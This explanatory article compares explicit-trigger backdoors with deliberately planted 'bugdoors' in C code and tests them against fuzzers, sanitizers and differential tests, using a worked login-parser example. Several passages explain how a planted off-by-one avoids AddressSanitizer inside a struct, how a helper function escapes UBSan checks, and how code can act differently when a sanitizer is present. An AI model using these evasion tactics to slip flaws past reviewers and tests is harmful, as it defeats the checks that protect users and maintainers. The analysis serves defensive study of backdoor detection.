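# Backdoors disguised as bugs and backdoors with explicit triggers: what fuzzers, sanitizers and differential tests catch, and what a finding says about intent

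## Two ways to hide a backdoor in code

A backdoor is a hidden way into a computer system that someone with access to its design or code put there on purpose. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *code-level* backdoors, which sit in the code of ordinary programs such as file servers or command-line tools, from backdoors in processor hardware, in the mathematics of encryption algorithms and in machine-learning models trained on poisoned data. A user who knows about a code-level backdoor can give the program a particular input and get rights it should have refused. Fuzzers, sanitizers and differential tests, which look for faults by running a program, apply mainly to code-level backdoors.

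Attackers have planted such backdoors in widely used software, including the web language PHP and the file servers ProFTPD and vsFTPd, and several router manufacturers have shipped them in their own firmware, the software built into a device. The database Borland Interbase let in anyone who gave the username "politically" and the password "correct". Wysopal and Eng report in *Static Detection of Application Backdoors* that this backdoor was present for seven years and was discovered in 2001, shortly after the source code became public.

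A reviewer who finds those two words in the code will have little doubt about intent. A less obvious method is to plant a mistake. Wysopal and Eng count a backdoor disguised as a programming error among the subtlest kinds, and security researchers call it a *bugdoor*. Aitel (2024), in *Bugdoor vs Backdoor*, a post to a security mailing list, describes a programmer who joins a large project and contributes code that corrupts memory on certain inputs, or that "does authentication slightly wrong in certain circumstances". If somebody later finds the flaw, the programmer can claim it was an accident. The flaw's *deniability* is how plausible that claim would be.

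### The four parts of a backdoor

In *Backdoors* (2018), Thomas and Francillon complained that researchers and journalists used the word "backdoor" without a rigorous definition. They define it as an intentional construct that undermines the expected security of a system by giving access to privileged functions or information. In their account, every backdoor has four parts and needs all of them to work. The *input source* is the channel through which the activating value arrives, such as a network connection, the keyboard or the system clock. The *trigger* is the condition that this value has to meet. The *payload* is what the program does once the trigger is met to reach the *privileged state*, in which the attacker has access that he should not have.

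A Tenda router, one of the paper's real cases, illustrates the four parts. Its web server listens on a second network port, which is the input source. The trigger is a packet with the right identifying string and command byte. The payload passes the rest of that packet to the operating system to run as a command. The privileged state is whatever the attacker's command brings about.

The four parts are based on a model of the system as a finite-state machine, a diagram of states joined by arrows. The machine is written θ = (S, i, F, Σ, δ), where S is the set of states, i the initial state, F the set of final states and Σ the set of conditions that can cause a change of state. The function δ gives the next state for each state and condition. Thomas and Francillon describe four versions of this machine for the same system: as the developer understands it, as it actually runs, as its users expect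 it, and as an analyst reconstructs it by taking the program apart. A backdoor is present, wholly or in part, in the developer's machine and the actual one, but missing from the one users expect.

They use these diagrams to show how a hard-coded password differs from a planted mistake. The difference is in the arrow from trigger to payload. If the developer wrote that arrow into the code as a branch, the transition is *explicit*, and an analyst who reads the program closely enough will find it. If the arrow exists only because of a flaw, no branch corresponds to it, and the analyst has to add it to the diagram to describe how a suitable input pushes the program off its intended course. Their example is a login function that copies a username and a password into an 80-byte block of memory without checking that both fit. A long enough password overwrites the memory beyond the block and, with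 the right content, diverts the program to the payload.

The same overflow could be an honest mistake, so Thomas and Francillon distinguish intentional backdoors, deniable backdoors and accidental vulnerabilities. All eleven real backdoors they tabulate have explicit transitions. Planted flaws may be undercounted, though, because a successful bugdoor is recorded as an ordinary vulnerability, whereas anyone who reads the code can recognize a hard-coded password as a backdoor. Wysopal and Eng acknowledge that many of the flaws attackers exploited in the preceding decade could have been deliberate, and that nobody can know for sure.

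### One login parser, two backdoors

Suppose a server written in C receives login messages over the network. The first byte of a message gives the length of the user's name, and the name follows. The parser copies the name into a 32-byte field and adds a zero byte, which marks the end of a text in C. The byte directly after that field, in the same struct (a C record whose fields lie together in memory), indicates to the rest of the server whether the user must still give a password. Other parts of the server set this byte to 0 for connections they have already verified, but the parser should always leave it at 1.

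```c
struct login {
    char          name[32];
    unsigned char must_auth;      /* 1 = ask for a password */
};

int parse_login(struct login *l, const unsigned char *msg, size_t size)
{
    if (size < 1) return -1;
    size_t len = msg[0];          /* stated length of the name */
    if (len >= 32 || len > size - 1) return -1;

    l->must_auth = 1;
    memcpy(l->name, msg + 1, len);
    l->name[len] = '\0';
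    return 0;
}
```

This version is correct. The field has room for 31 characters and the closing zero, and the parser rejects anything longer.

Version A keeps all of it and adds two lines before the final `return`:

```c
    if (len >= 4 && memcmp(l->name, "\x8f\x1d\xe2\x47", 4) == 0)
        l->must_auth = 0;
```

The function `memcmp` compares two blocks of memory. If the name begins with the four secret bytes, the parser clears `must_auth`, and the server opens a session without requiring a password.

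Version B adds nothing. It drops one character from the length check:

```c
    if (len > 32 || len > size - 1) return -1;
```

Now a name of exactly 32 characters passes the length check. The copy fills the field through its last byte, `name[31]`, and writes the terminating zero to `name[32]`, one byte past the end. The C standard leaves the effect of this write undefined, but compilers ordinarily produce a plain one-byte store, which changes `must_auth`, the byte at that address, from 1 to 0. The attacker gets the same session without a password, although no statement in the parser grants it.

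Of the four parts, only the trigger differs between the two versions. In both, the input source is the network connection, the payload changes a single byte from 1 to 0, and the privileged state is the open session. Version A has an explicit trigger, a comparison with a secret value. Kokkonis and colleagues use an example built the same way, an altered copy of the Unix tool sudo that lets through anyone who types "let_me_in". Version B's trigger is a flaw, milder than the overflow that Thomas and Francillon describe because it never diverts the program to foreign code. Every instruction runs in the order the source gives, and only a piece of data is wrong.

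An attacker who chooses Version B gives up exclusive use. A customer who happened to pick a 32-character name would also get in without a password, and might report it. Aitel's main argument against bugdoors is that fuzzers and rival hackers can find them, and then anyone with the skill can use them. An intelligence service that wants an entrance for "nobody but us" will therefore prefer an explicit check, ideally one tied to a cryptographic key. The four bytes of Version A fall well short of that, because anyone who extracts them from the program has the same access as its author. Aitel also objects that attacks through corrupted memory are never wholly reliable and fail at the worst moment. That seems right for overflows that have to take over a running program, but hardly for Version B, where one known byte is written to the same place every time.

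Some disguised backdoors don't fit neatly into one category. In 2003 somebody altered a copy of the Linux kernel's source code so that one system call, when made with an unusual pair of options, appeared to check whether the caller was root, the user with full privileges. The line contained `uid = 0`, which makes the caller root, instead of `uid == 0`, which only checks. Wysopal and Eng, who reproduce the code, describe it as a backdoor disguised as a common programming flaw. The kernel's maintainers removed it before it reached any user. The code contains both the condition and the grant of privilege, so the transition is explicit in Thomas and Francillon's sense, but a reader could take it for a typing error.

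### Tests that run the code

A *fuzzer* runs a program repeatedly on generated inputs, many of them malformed. The name dates from 1990, when Miller and colleagues used "fuzz" for a program that sent streams of random characters to a target (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018, *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*). Many fuzzers today start with a few sample inputs, called *seeds*, and make small random changes to them. When a changed input reaches code that earlier inputs did not, the fuzzer usually keeps it as a new seed. A *harness* is a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. For the login parser, the harness would need only a few lines to call `parse_login` on each generated byte string.

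A fuzzer needs a rule, called the *oracle*, for deciding which of its millions of runs went wrong. Manès and colleagues define it, for security testing, as a program that determines whether a given execution violates a specific security policy. Early fuzzers used the simplest policy, that the program must not crash. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (2026) notes that current fuzzers may also watch for hangs and failed assertions (checks that the programmer wrote into the code).

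A *sanitizer* makes the oracle more sensitive. It is a set of checks that the compiler builds into the program, each of which reports a particular class of fault, such as out-of-bounds memory access, when it occurs. Without the checks, the program might carry on with no sign of the fault. Song, Lettner and colleagues (2018) argue in *SoK* that because sanitizers observe the actual execution, they can find bugs that other kinds of analysis miss.

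A *differential test* runs the same input through two programs that should behave the same way, such as two consecutive releases or two independent implementations of one protocol. Any difference in their behaviour is a finding. The tester does not need to know the right answer in advance, but the difference alone does not show which program is wrong.

These tools can find a backdoor only if some input triggers it and an oracle detects the effect. If a fuzzer sends Version B a 32-character name, an oracle that watches only for crashes will miss the backdoor, because the parser returns normally and the server just skips authentication. If the harness instead checks `must_auth` after every call and raises an alarm when it is 0, it will expose Version A, but only once an input begins with the four secret bytes.

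Thomas and Francillon's definition of detection is similarly demanding, though it assumes a human analyst. The analyst's reconstructed machine must contain the states and transitions of both the trigger and the payload, and a path from the trigger to the payload. None of the four existing detection tools they examined accounted for all four parts of a backdoor in their model.

Researchers have disagreed about whether it is harder to trigger a backdoor or to notice that it has opened. Wysopal and Eng, writing around 2007, held that most kinds of application backdoor are impossible to detect by running the program, because they depend on secret data or functions that a tester has no way to probe for. Fuzzers have since acquired techniques for working out the fixed values with which a program compares its input, including many hard-coded passwords. Kokkonis and colleagues thought the difficulty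 now lay mainly in noticing that a backdoor had opened, since a well-coded one does not crash. They do not treat triggering as solved in general. They left the backdoor in the compression software xz out of their benchmark because only the holder of a private key can trigger it, and no fuzzer could produce the necessary input in reasonable time.

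## How a fuzzer reaches a hidden trigger or a hidden flaw

Most fuzzers in wide use choose their inputs by *coverage*, the record of which parts of a program a run has executed. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) made the method popular, and its successor is AFL++. *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) describes three components that all fuzzers of this family share: a queue of saved inputs, a set of mutators that alter them, and a map of the code each run reached.

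The map records *edges*, which are steps from one block of instructions to the next, so each outcome of an `if` has its own edge. Kokkonis and colleagues explain that AFL++ usually adds instructions at compile time that increment one byte of the map each time execution follows the corresponding edge.

The fuzzer takes an input from the queue, changes it, runs the program on the result and checks the map. If the run took an edge that no earlier run had taken, the fuzzer adds the changed input to the queue. Otherwise it discards that input and tries another change. AFL starts with systematic changes, such as flipping each bit in turn, then makes several random changes at once, and sometimes splices two queued inputs together.

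Suppose a tester fuzzes Version A of the login parser from a single seed, the byte 5 followed by "alice". The seed is six bytes long, so there are 48 bits to flip. One flip changes the length from 5 to 37, which the parser rejects as too long for the field. Another changes it to 7, which the parser rejects because only five characters follow. A third changes it to 1, and the parser accepts the one-character name but skips the comparison with the secret, which needs at least four characters. Each of these inputs takes a new edge and joins the queue. Flips inside "alice" reach no new edges. After 48 runs the fuzzer has executed everything in the function except the return for an empty message and the line that clears `must_auth`.

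### Guessing four secret bytes

The program reaches that line only if the name begins with the four secret bytes. The `if` tests only whether `memcmp` found the two blocks equal, so a name with three correct bytes produces the same edge as a name with none. The fuzzer therefore has no basis for keeping the closer guess, and it has to get all four bytes right in a single run.

Four bytes can take 2^32 values, about 4.3 billion, and random guessing needs that many runs on average to hit a particular one. At 1,000 runs a second, that takes just under 50 days. For a 512-byte image file, lecture slides from the University of Virginia put the number of tests needed at hundreds if a bug depends on changing one particular byte, tens of thousands if that byte also needs a particular value, and perhaps tens of millions if a second byte has to change too.

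A faster fuzzer helps only with short secrets. Small programs that reject most inputs immediately can run about 200,000 times a second, which would cut the 50 days to six hours. Guessing an eight-byte secret at that speed would still take nearly three million years.

In August 2016 a programmer with the nickname laf-intel announced a remedy on the AFL mailing list, under the title *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016). The compiler rewrites each comparison of a long value as a chain of short ones. For Version A the result is equivalent to this:

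```c
if (len >= 4)
    if (l->name[0] == '\x8f')
        if (l->name[1] == '\x1d')
            if (l->name[2] == '\xe2')
                if (l->name[3] == '\x47')
                    l->must_auth = 0;
```

The program behaves as before, but every correct byte now leads to a new edge, and the fuzzer keeps the input that reached it. Each byte takes about 256 guesses, so all four take about 1,024 runs, or roughly one second. This assumes the fuzzer changes only the byte that matters. If it instead changes one of the message's six bytes at random each time, it needs about 6,000 runs.

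Konstantin Serebryany answered in the same thread with a variant for another fuzzer, libFuzzer. It leaves the comparison whole, counts the bits that differ between the two sides, and treats each new count at that place in the program as new coverage. On woff2, a program for web fonts, libFuzzer without this addition was stuck at a coverage count of 24 after two million runs. With it, the count reached 173 in about half as many runs. Michał Zalewski, who wrote AFL, saw hardly any gain on two image programs, in benchmarks that he called "admittedly crappy". Serebryany said the same of his own. The technique seems to matter most where the input must match a fixed value before the rest of the program can run, and the payload of a backdoor with an explicit trigger runs only after such a match.

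### Copying the secret from the comparison

Aschermann and colleagues removed most of the guessing with their fuzzer, REDQUEEN. Many programs compare input bytes with a fixed value before doing anything else to them, so both the input bytes and the fixed value are in memory during the comparison. REDQUEEN reads both and copies the fixed value into the input. Its developers call the relation it relies on *input-to-state correspondence*.

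On Version A, REDQUEEN would run the seed once with breakpoints on every comparison and on function calls that might be comparisons. The breakpoint at `memcmp` would show that the call compares "alic" with the four secret bytes. On the assumption that "alic" came directly from the message, REDQUEEN would look for those letters there, replace them with the secret and run the program again. The program would then take the missing edge, so REDQUEEN would add the new message to the queue.

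A program may store a number with its bytes in reverse order or read it from decimal text, so REDQUEEN also tries a short list of such encodings. In a file of mostly zeros, the compared value may occur in tens of thousands of places. Before searching, REDQUEEN therefore overwrites as much of the input as it can with random bytes without changing the path through the program, which typically takes a few hundred runs. The compared value then usually occurs in only one place.

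Aschermann and colleagues tested REDQUEEN on LAVA-M, a set of 2,265 bugs that other researchers had inserted into four Unix utilities. In five-hour runs, it found all but two. The utility *who* contained 2,136 of the bugs. REDQUEEN found 2,134 of these, while VUzzer, an earlier fuzzer with a slower kind of analysis, found 50. Aschermann and colleagues also reported 65 new bugs in real programs and file-system drivers. They warn that artificial bugs like those in LAVA-M do not represent real vulnerabilities, but this warning applies less to explicit backdoors, which are also inserted on purpose.

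Both techniques are now options in AFL++. Comparison splitting is off by default, according to the notes on AFL++'s *laf-intel instrumentation*. The newer option, CmpLog, is based on REDQUEEN. AFL++'s documentation describes it as fast and usually the better of the two, provided the program does not transform the input before comparing it. To use it, the tester has to compile the program a second time. In an example campaign against the image library libwebp, the security firm SRLabs built five copies, including one for CmpLog, one for split comparisons and one with a sanitizer. So whether AFL++ gets through Version A's check in seconds depends on how the tester built the program. With neither option, and no dictionary of likely strings, the fuzzer has to guess all four bytes at once.

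### Checksums, hashes and signatures

REDQUEEN can also get past checksums, which, unlike fixed values, change whenever the input does. A PNG image, for example, stores a checksum beside each chunk of data, and a program that opens the file recomputes the checksum and compares the two. REDQUEEN disables the check, fuzzes the code behind it and then repairs each promising input by copying the number the program computed into the field where the file stores it. In tests on a small PNG library, REDQUEEN covered as much code as it did on a copy with the checks removed, while the same fuzzer without these additions found very few paths.

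This works because the program itself computes the right answer. It fails when a backdoor hashes the password and compares the result with a stored hash. The fuzzer can read both values, but the hash of its guess appears nowhere in the input, so there is nothing to overwrite. Splitting the comparison into single bytes doesn't help either. The fuzzer can match the first byte of the hash in about 256 tries, but any further change to the password scrambles the whole hash, including the byte that already matched. The fuzzer therefore has to guess the whole password, which is feasible only if the password isn't long and random.

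A trigger that requires a digital signature is even harder for a fuzzer to reach. The program checks the signature with a public key it contains, but making a valid signature takes the private key, which only the attacker holds. The program therefore never computes a valid signature that a fuzzer could copy. The xz backdoor relied on such a check.

Milder transformations can also defeat input-to-state matching. Aschermann and colleagues name compressed data, table lookups and base64 (a way of writing binary data as text). They could easily have added base64 to REDQUEEN's list of encodings.

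A tester can also remove a check by hand before fuzzing. REDQUEEN discards any input that it cannot repair for the original program. This makes sense for ordinary bugs, since a crash that nobody can cause in the real program is a false alarm. It is the wrong rule in a search for backdoors, because code that grants access behind a check only one person can pass is what the tester is looking for.

Even if the fuzzer never gets past the check, its coverage report can help a reviewer find the backdoor. The report lists the lines that no input reached, which for Version A would include the line that clears `must_auth`. A reviewer who reads the whole list may well notice that line, but in a large project it would be among thousands that the fuzzer missed for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

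### Reaching the faulty line in Version B

In version B, by contrast, the 48 single-bit flips from the same seed cover the whole function except the return for an empty message. The covered code includes the faulty length check and the line that writes the closing zero, so a coverage report would show both as tested.

The fault occurs only when the stated length is exactly 32. Names of 5, 31 and 32 characters all take the same edges, so edge coverage doesn't guide the fuzzer toward 32. The fuzzer therefore also discards a 32-character name unless the oracle reports a fault during that run.

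A fuzzer can produce such a run by chance, because the length is a single byte. The message has to be at least 33 bytes long, one for the length and 32 for the name. Given a 40-byte seed, a mutator that puts a random value in a random position will set the length to 32 about once every 10,000 runs, or every ten seconds.

Input-to-state matching is quicker. The parser compares the length with 32, and REDQUEEN would try 31, 32 and 33 because it cannot distinguish a test for equality from a test for order. Aschermann and colleagues observed that trying the neighbouring values made REDQUEEN more likely to trigger off-by-one bugs, like the one in Version B.

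Both shortcuts depend on details of this parser. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives an example in which the critical value never appears in a comparison. A function in a small web server subtracts a padding size chosen by the client from a number, then divides by the result. If the padding is exactly 4,312 bytes, the program divides by zero. The fuzzer had run the function 1,910 times without finding this. CmpLog would not have helped, because it records only values that the program compares. A LibFuzzer option that also tracks divisions would have worked.

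The author's remedy is *value coverage*, which divides a variable's range into intervals and counts each newly reached interval as new coverage. Tracking every variable this way would give the fuzzer too many paths to explore, so someone has to choose which variables matter. If the flaw was planted, the tester has to choose without knowing where the attacker put it.

### Five million runs of one line in FFmpeg

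Automated testing tools can run a flawed line of code many times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an announcement by the AI company, reported in April that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that much software uses to play or convert video. According to the announcement, which gives no source for the figure, automated testing tools had hit the vulnerable line five million times without catching the problem. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that FFmpeg publicly thanked Anthropic for working patches, so the flaw itself is not in doubt.

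Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, explain how the flaw works. The video format H.264 divides each frame into slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table that records which slice each block of pixels belongs to. The entries are 16-bit numbers, and FFmpeg fills the table with the highest possible value, 65,535, to mean "no slice yet". The slice counter has no such limit. If an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last one is number 65,535. FFmpeg then mistakes an empty position beside a block for a neighbour in the same slice, and writes outside the memory allocated for the picture.

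Ordinary video has a few slices per frame. Coverage feedback does little to steer a fuzzer toward frames with thousands, because the extra slices run code that the first few already reached. The slice number is also a running count rather than a value stored in the file, so input-to-state matching has no bytes to overwrite. Millions of runs with low slice numbers therefore test the line little better than a few dozen.

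Carlini and colleagues trace the underlying mistake to 2003 and say that a 2010 rewrite of the code turned it into a vulnerability. They do not rate the vulnerability as critical, because an attacker can write only a few bytes out of bounds and would have trouble turning that into a working attack. They do not suggest that anybody planted it, but a saboteur could have written the same code, and the same fuzzers would have missed it.

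### What harnesses, seeds and time limits leave out

Fuzzers had reached the code containing FFmpeg's flaw, but many other old flaws are in code that fuzzers never ran. Much of the evidence comes from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects for free. In *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, Ding and Le Goues analysed 23,907 bugs from 316 projects and concluded that the service often finds bugs quickly.

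A GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in the media framework GStreamer in December 2024, after seven years of continuous fuzzing. GStreamer had two active harnesses, which reached about 19 per cent of its code, while the encryption library OpenSSL has 139 harnesses. Some projects in OSS-Fuzz do not compile there, so OSS-Fuzz does not test them, though their developers may believe they are protected.

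The PDF library Poppler appeared better tested, with 16 harnesses and about 60 per cent coverage. But the OSS-Fuzz build left out DjVuLibre, a separate library that Ubuntu's default document viewer also relied on. A flaw there let an attacker take over a computer once its user opened a malicious file. Researchers also kept finding flaws in Exiv2, which handles the descriptive data inside photographs, after three years of fuzzing. GitHub's explanation is that people who fuzz media formats concentrate on code that reads files and neglect code that writes them. Fuzzing would miss either form of backdoor in code that is left out or neglected like this, however simple the trigger.

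A harness can also hide a flaw in code it reaches. Suppose the harness for the login parser cuts every message to 32 bytes. One byte gives the length, which leaves at most 31 for the name, and the parser rejects any message whose stated length exceeds what follows. The coverage report for Version B would look the same, but the fault could never occur. Seeds have a similar but weaker effect. A fuzzer that starts from the six-byte "alice" message must first lengthen it to 33 bytes, and doing so adds no coverage.

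OSS-Fuzz data also suggest that code coverage is a poor predictor of bug detection. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2026) compared projects by programming language and found that fuzzers covered a larger share of newly changed code in Python projects but took longer to find bugs there. Languages differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

Time also limits what a fuzzer can find. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) contrasts the usual advice to fuzz for at least a week, and ideally 30 days, with the short, frequent sessions of continuous fuzzing. It cites earlier work in which 15-minute sessions were enough to detect critical bugs. At 1,000 runs a second, a 15-minute session allows 900,000 runs, which is ample for Version A with split comparisons but gives about one chance in 4,800 of guessing all four bytes at once.

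Fuzzers also limit the time and input size of each run. According to GitHub, they typically stop a run after one to ten milliseconds, and AFL accepts inputs of at most 1 MB. Only an input larger than 2 GB triggers one flaw in the library libxml2. Another flaw, in Poppler, appears only after a counter has gone through all 2^32 of its values, which took twelve hours for the researcher who found it.

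These cases don't show how often fuzzers miss flaws. Donaldson (2026) points out that a fuzzer's findings depend on how thoroughly earlier campaigns hardened the system, as well as on how good the fuzzer is. Old flaws in OSS-Fuzz projects are the ones earlier fuzzing missed, so they are likely to be harder to find than average. A bugdoor added today has not been through that selection. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* cites a 2021 study in which recent code changes had introduced 77 per cent of the bugs that fuzzing found. An attacker who plants an ordinary overflow in a well-fuzzed project therefore runs a real risk of early discovery, and has reason to choose a flaw that needs an unusual value, a very large input or a function that no harness calls.

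## What sanitizers report and what they let pass

A fuzzer will treat Version B's 32-character name as a finding only if a sanitizer reports the stray zero byte. Testers of C programs usually choose among three sanitizers. AddressSanitizer reports accesses to forbidden memory, MemorySanitizer reports decisions based on values the program never set, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports some other operations whose result the C standard leaves undefined.

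### Shadow memory and poisoned zones

AddressSanitizer records which bytes of memory a program may access. To keep this record compact, Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, in *AddressSanitizer*, used the fact that C's allocation function `malloc` typically returns addresses that are multiples of eight. Within any aligned group of eight bytes, the accessible ones therefore come first. Such a group has only nine possible states, from zero accessible bytes to eight, so one *shadow byte* can record which one applies.

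Trail of Bits' *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024) calls these groups granules. A shadow byte of 0 means that all eight bytes of the granule are accessible, and a value *k* from 1 to 7 means that only the first *k* are. A negative value means that none are, and the specific value gives the reason, such as that the program has already freed the memory. The shadow bytes are stored together in a region that takes up an eighth of the address space. To find the shadow byte for an address, the program divides the address by eight and adds a fixed offset.

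The compiler inserts a check before each read or write. For an access of one, two or four bytes it amounts to this:

```
k = shadow byte at (address / 8) + offset
if k is not 0 and (address mod 8) + size > k:
    report the fault and stop
```

A ten-byte array that starts at an address divisible by eight has the shadow bytes 0 and 2. A write to the last element, at index 9, gives 1 + 1 = 2, which is not greater than 2, so the program continues. A write to index 10 gives 2 + 1 = 3, so the program stops with a report.

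In an ordinary program, another variable may begin soon after the array, and a write that reaches it would touch accessible memory. AddressSanitizer therefore surrounds objects with *redzones*, strips of unused memory that it marks as forbidden, or "poisoned". Its version of `malloc` adds them around blocks on the heap, the memory a program requests while it runs. The compiler adds them around global variables and around local variables on the stack. When the program frees a heap block, AddressSanitizer poisons the whole block and holds it in a queue, the *quarantine*, so that a leftover pointer leads to poisoned memory instead of a new object.

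According to Microsoft's documentation, the shadow bytes start at zero, so AddressSanitizer treats memory as accessible until something marks it otherwise. The tool checks only whether an address is forbidden, not whether it belongs to the object the programmer meant, and most of its documented gaps follow from this.

Serebryany and colleagues found that AddressSanitizer slowed programs by 73 per cent on average and more than tripled their memory use. LLVM, the project that develops the Clang compiler, puts the typical slowdown at a factor of two in its current manual, *AddressSanitizer*. With that slowdown, the fuzzer in the previous section, which hit the length 32 by chance about every ten seconds, would hit it about every twenty seconds.

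Developers of Google's Chromium browser used AddressSanitizer to find over 300 previously unknown bugs in ten months. Serebryany and colleagues report that 210 were uses of freed memory and 73 were heap overflows. These figures exclude any bugs the tool missed, so they can't be used to calculate its detection rate.

### The login parser under three sanitizers

AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer report nothing in Version A because it makes no forbidden memory access and performs no undefined operation. The comparison reads four bytes that the parser has just copied, and the line that clears `must_auth` writes to that field by name.

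MemorySanitizer reports nothing either. It tracks which bits of memory the program has initialized and reports branches that depend on uninitialized ones. Version A tests `len >= 4` before it compares. Without that test, the comparison could read the fourth byte of a freshly allocated struct, which a two-character name leaves unset, and MemorySanitizer could report the line that contains the backdoor.

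For Version B, AddressSanitizer's result depends on the memory layout. Suppose first that the name is a separate 32-byte array and the flag is stored elsewhere. The array's four shadow bytes are 0, and a redzone follows the array. The program writes the name's terminating zero to the first byte of the redzone. The shadow byte there is negative, so AddressSanitizer reports the write and stops the program.

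In `struct login`, however, the name and the flag form one 33-byte object. Its shadow bytes are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, where the final 1 marks `must_auth` as a byte the program may write. The stray zero is written to that byte, at offset 32. The check computes 0 + 1 = 1, which is not greater than 1, so AddressSanitizer does not report the write.

An attacker would prefer the struct anyway, because C keeps a struct's fields in the order they are declared, so the flag directly follows the name in practically every build. A compiler may arrange separate variables in any way, so a stray write that reaches the flag in one build could hit something else in the next.

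UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer can still report Version B. LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer* lists a `bounds` check, which reports an out-of-range array index when the compiler can determine the array's length. The faulty write is `l->name[len] = '\0'`, and `name` is declared with 32 elements, so the compiler can add a check that `len` is less than 32. An index of 32 then produces a report regardless of what follows the array in memory.

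By default, though, the program prints the report and continues, so a fuzzer that watches only for crashes would discard the input. The tester has to compile with `-fno-sanitize-recover`, which makes the program exit after a report, or with `-fsanitize-trap`, which makes it execute an instruction that normally kills it.

The author of Version B can also avoid the check by moving the write into a helper function:

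```c
static void end_text(char *s, size_t n) { s[n] = '\0'; }
```

The parser would call `end_text(l->name, len)`. Inside the helper, `s` is a pointer with no declared length, so the compiler has no bound to check `n` against. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer also has an `object-size` check, which applies when the optimizer can work out the size of the whole object, but it would not help here because offset 32 lies inside the 33-byte struct. The helper looks harmless, and many C projects contain something like it.

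| Code under test, once the trigger is met | AddressSanitizer | MemorySanitizer | UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (`bounds`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | no report | no report | no report |
| Version B, name in an array of its own | report | no report | report |
| Version B, name and flag in one struct | no report | no report | report |
| Version B, one struct, write in a helper function | no report | no report | no report |

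These outcomes are deduced from how the tools work, not observed in test runs. AddressSanitizer and MemorySanitizer cannot be used in the same build, so a tester who wants all three tools needs at least two builds of the program.

### Overflows inside one object

Programmers have run into the struct problem by accident. In *Known limitation or intra-object-overflow not working?*, a message to an LLVM mailing list, Pusl (2018) reported that AddressSanitizer normally caught his buffer overflows but missed them when the array was inside a struct. His test program writes an eleventh element to each of two ten-integer arrays, one on its own and one in a struct with another integer after it.

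Pusl had compiled it with an experimental option that adds padding between an object's fields so that AddressSanitizer can poison the gaps. Clang applies this option only to certain C++ classes and ignores C structs, so it would do nothing for the login parser. Padding C structs could break separately compiled libraries, which may depend on the exact position of every field.

In another exchange on the LLVM lists, *Buildling with/without AddressSanitizer causes divergent execution behaviour*, AddressSanitizer reported a use of freed memory in a C++ program, but the programmer found that it had missed an earlier out-of-bounds write. According to the reply, the write had probably hit a neighbouring field of the same object, which AddressSanitizer could not detect, and the work on padding seemed to have stalled. The damage from that write led to a second fault that AddressSanitizer could detect.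 Version B causes no second fault, because a server that skips the password check is running its normal code.

AddressSanitizer has the same gap wherever a program manages its own memory. If a server requests one large block and divides it among its connections, AddressSanitizer puts redzones around the block but not between the pieces. Library developers can add calls that mark the unused parts as poisoned, as some do for C++ containers such as `std::vector`. According to LLVM, these checks are prone to false alarms when only part of a program has been compiled with AddressSanitizer.

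Newer tools have made redzone checks faster without changing what counts as an object. *RangeSanitizer* (Gorter and Giuffrida, 2025) stores the end of each object in the redzone before it and compares each access with that limit. Gorter and Giuffrida measured an average slowdown of 44 per cent, about half that of AddressSanitizer, and up to 70 per cent more fuzzing runs in the same time than with the best earlier sanitizers. They report that it detects every kind of memory error AddressSanitizer does and a few more. But for `struct login`, the stored limit would come after `must_auth`, so writing the stray zero would again count as a valid access.

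An older family of tools attaches limits to each pointer instead. These tools could catch even the helper-function variant of Version B if they gave a pointer to `name` the limits of that field rather than those of the whole struct. Gorter and Giuffrida explain that redzones replaced this design in practice because tracking limits for every pointer is slow and causes trouble in programs that convert pointers to integers and back.

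### Long jumps, recycled memory and missing checks

A write that lands beyond the redzone can also go undetected. Serebryany and colleagues give the example of a 100-byte array followed by a 1,000-byte one. A write to index 500 of the first may land inside the second, where every byte is accessible. They recommend redzones of up to 128 bytes when memory allows, which makes such misses less likely but doesn't rule them out.

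A fuzzer partly makes up for this when a planted flaw takes the index from the message, because the fuzzer will try many indexes and some will hit a redzone. If the flaw always writes at one fixed, distant offset, changing the message won't move the write into a redzone.

LLVM's *Hardware-assisted AddressSanitizer Design Documentation* describes a variant for 64-bit Arm processors, which ignore the top byte of a pointer, so that byte can hold a tag. If two objects have different tags, a pointer that moves from one to the other no longer matches the tag of the memory it reaches, however far apart the objects are. The fields of one struct would normally share a tag, so this variant doesn't help with Version B.

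The quarantine is also limited, by default to 256 MB in the version Serebryany and colleagues described. If a program frees a block and then frees another 256 MB, the first block leaves the quarantine and `malloc` may hand it out again. If it does, a write through the stale pointer changes a live object without a report. The limit hardly matters for most accidental bugs of this type, because the program uses the stale pointer soon after freeing the block. An attacker could write code that uses the pointer only after many more allocations and frees, but would then depend on `malloc` to put something useful in the same place.

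The fast check also misses some accesses that straddle a boundary. If a program writes a four-byte integer at offset 6 of an 8-byte array, the last two bytes fall outside the array, but the check reads only the shadow byte for the first granule, which is 0. Serebryany and colleagues did not fix this because every solution they considered slowed down the common case. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer's `alignment` check catches many of these accesses because it reports the use of a misaligned pointer whether or not the access stays within bounds.

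AddressSanitizer adds its checks only to code that the tester compiles with it. Its replacements for common functions such as `memcpy` also check some calls into system libraries, but it normally misses a fault inside a closed-source library. A programmer can exempt a function with an attribute in the source, and Clang also lets code test whether AddressSanitizer is on and behave differently if it is. LLVM documents both features for legitimate uses. A saboteur could use the second to remove a flaw from test builds and keep it in the released program, but a reviewer would have reason to question the line that does this.

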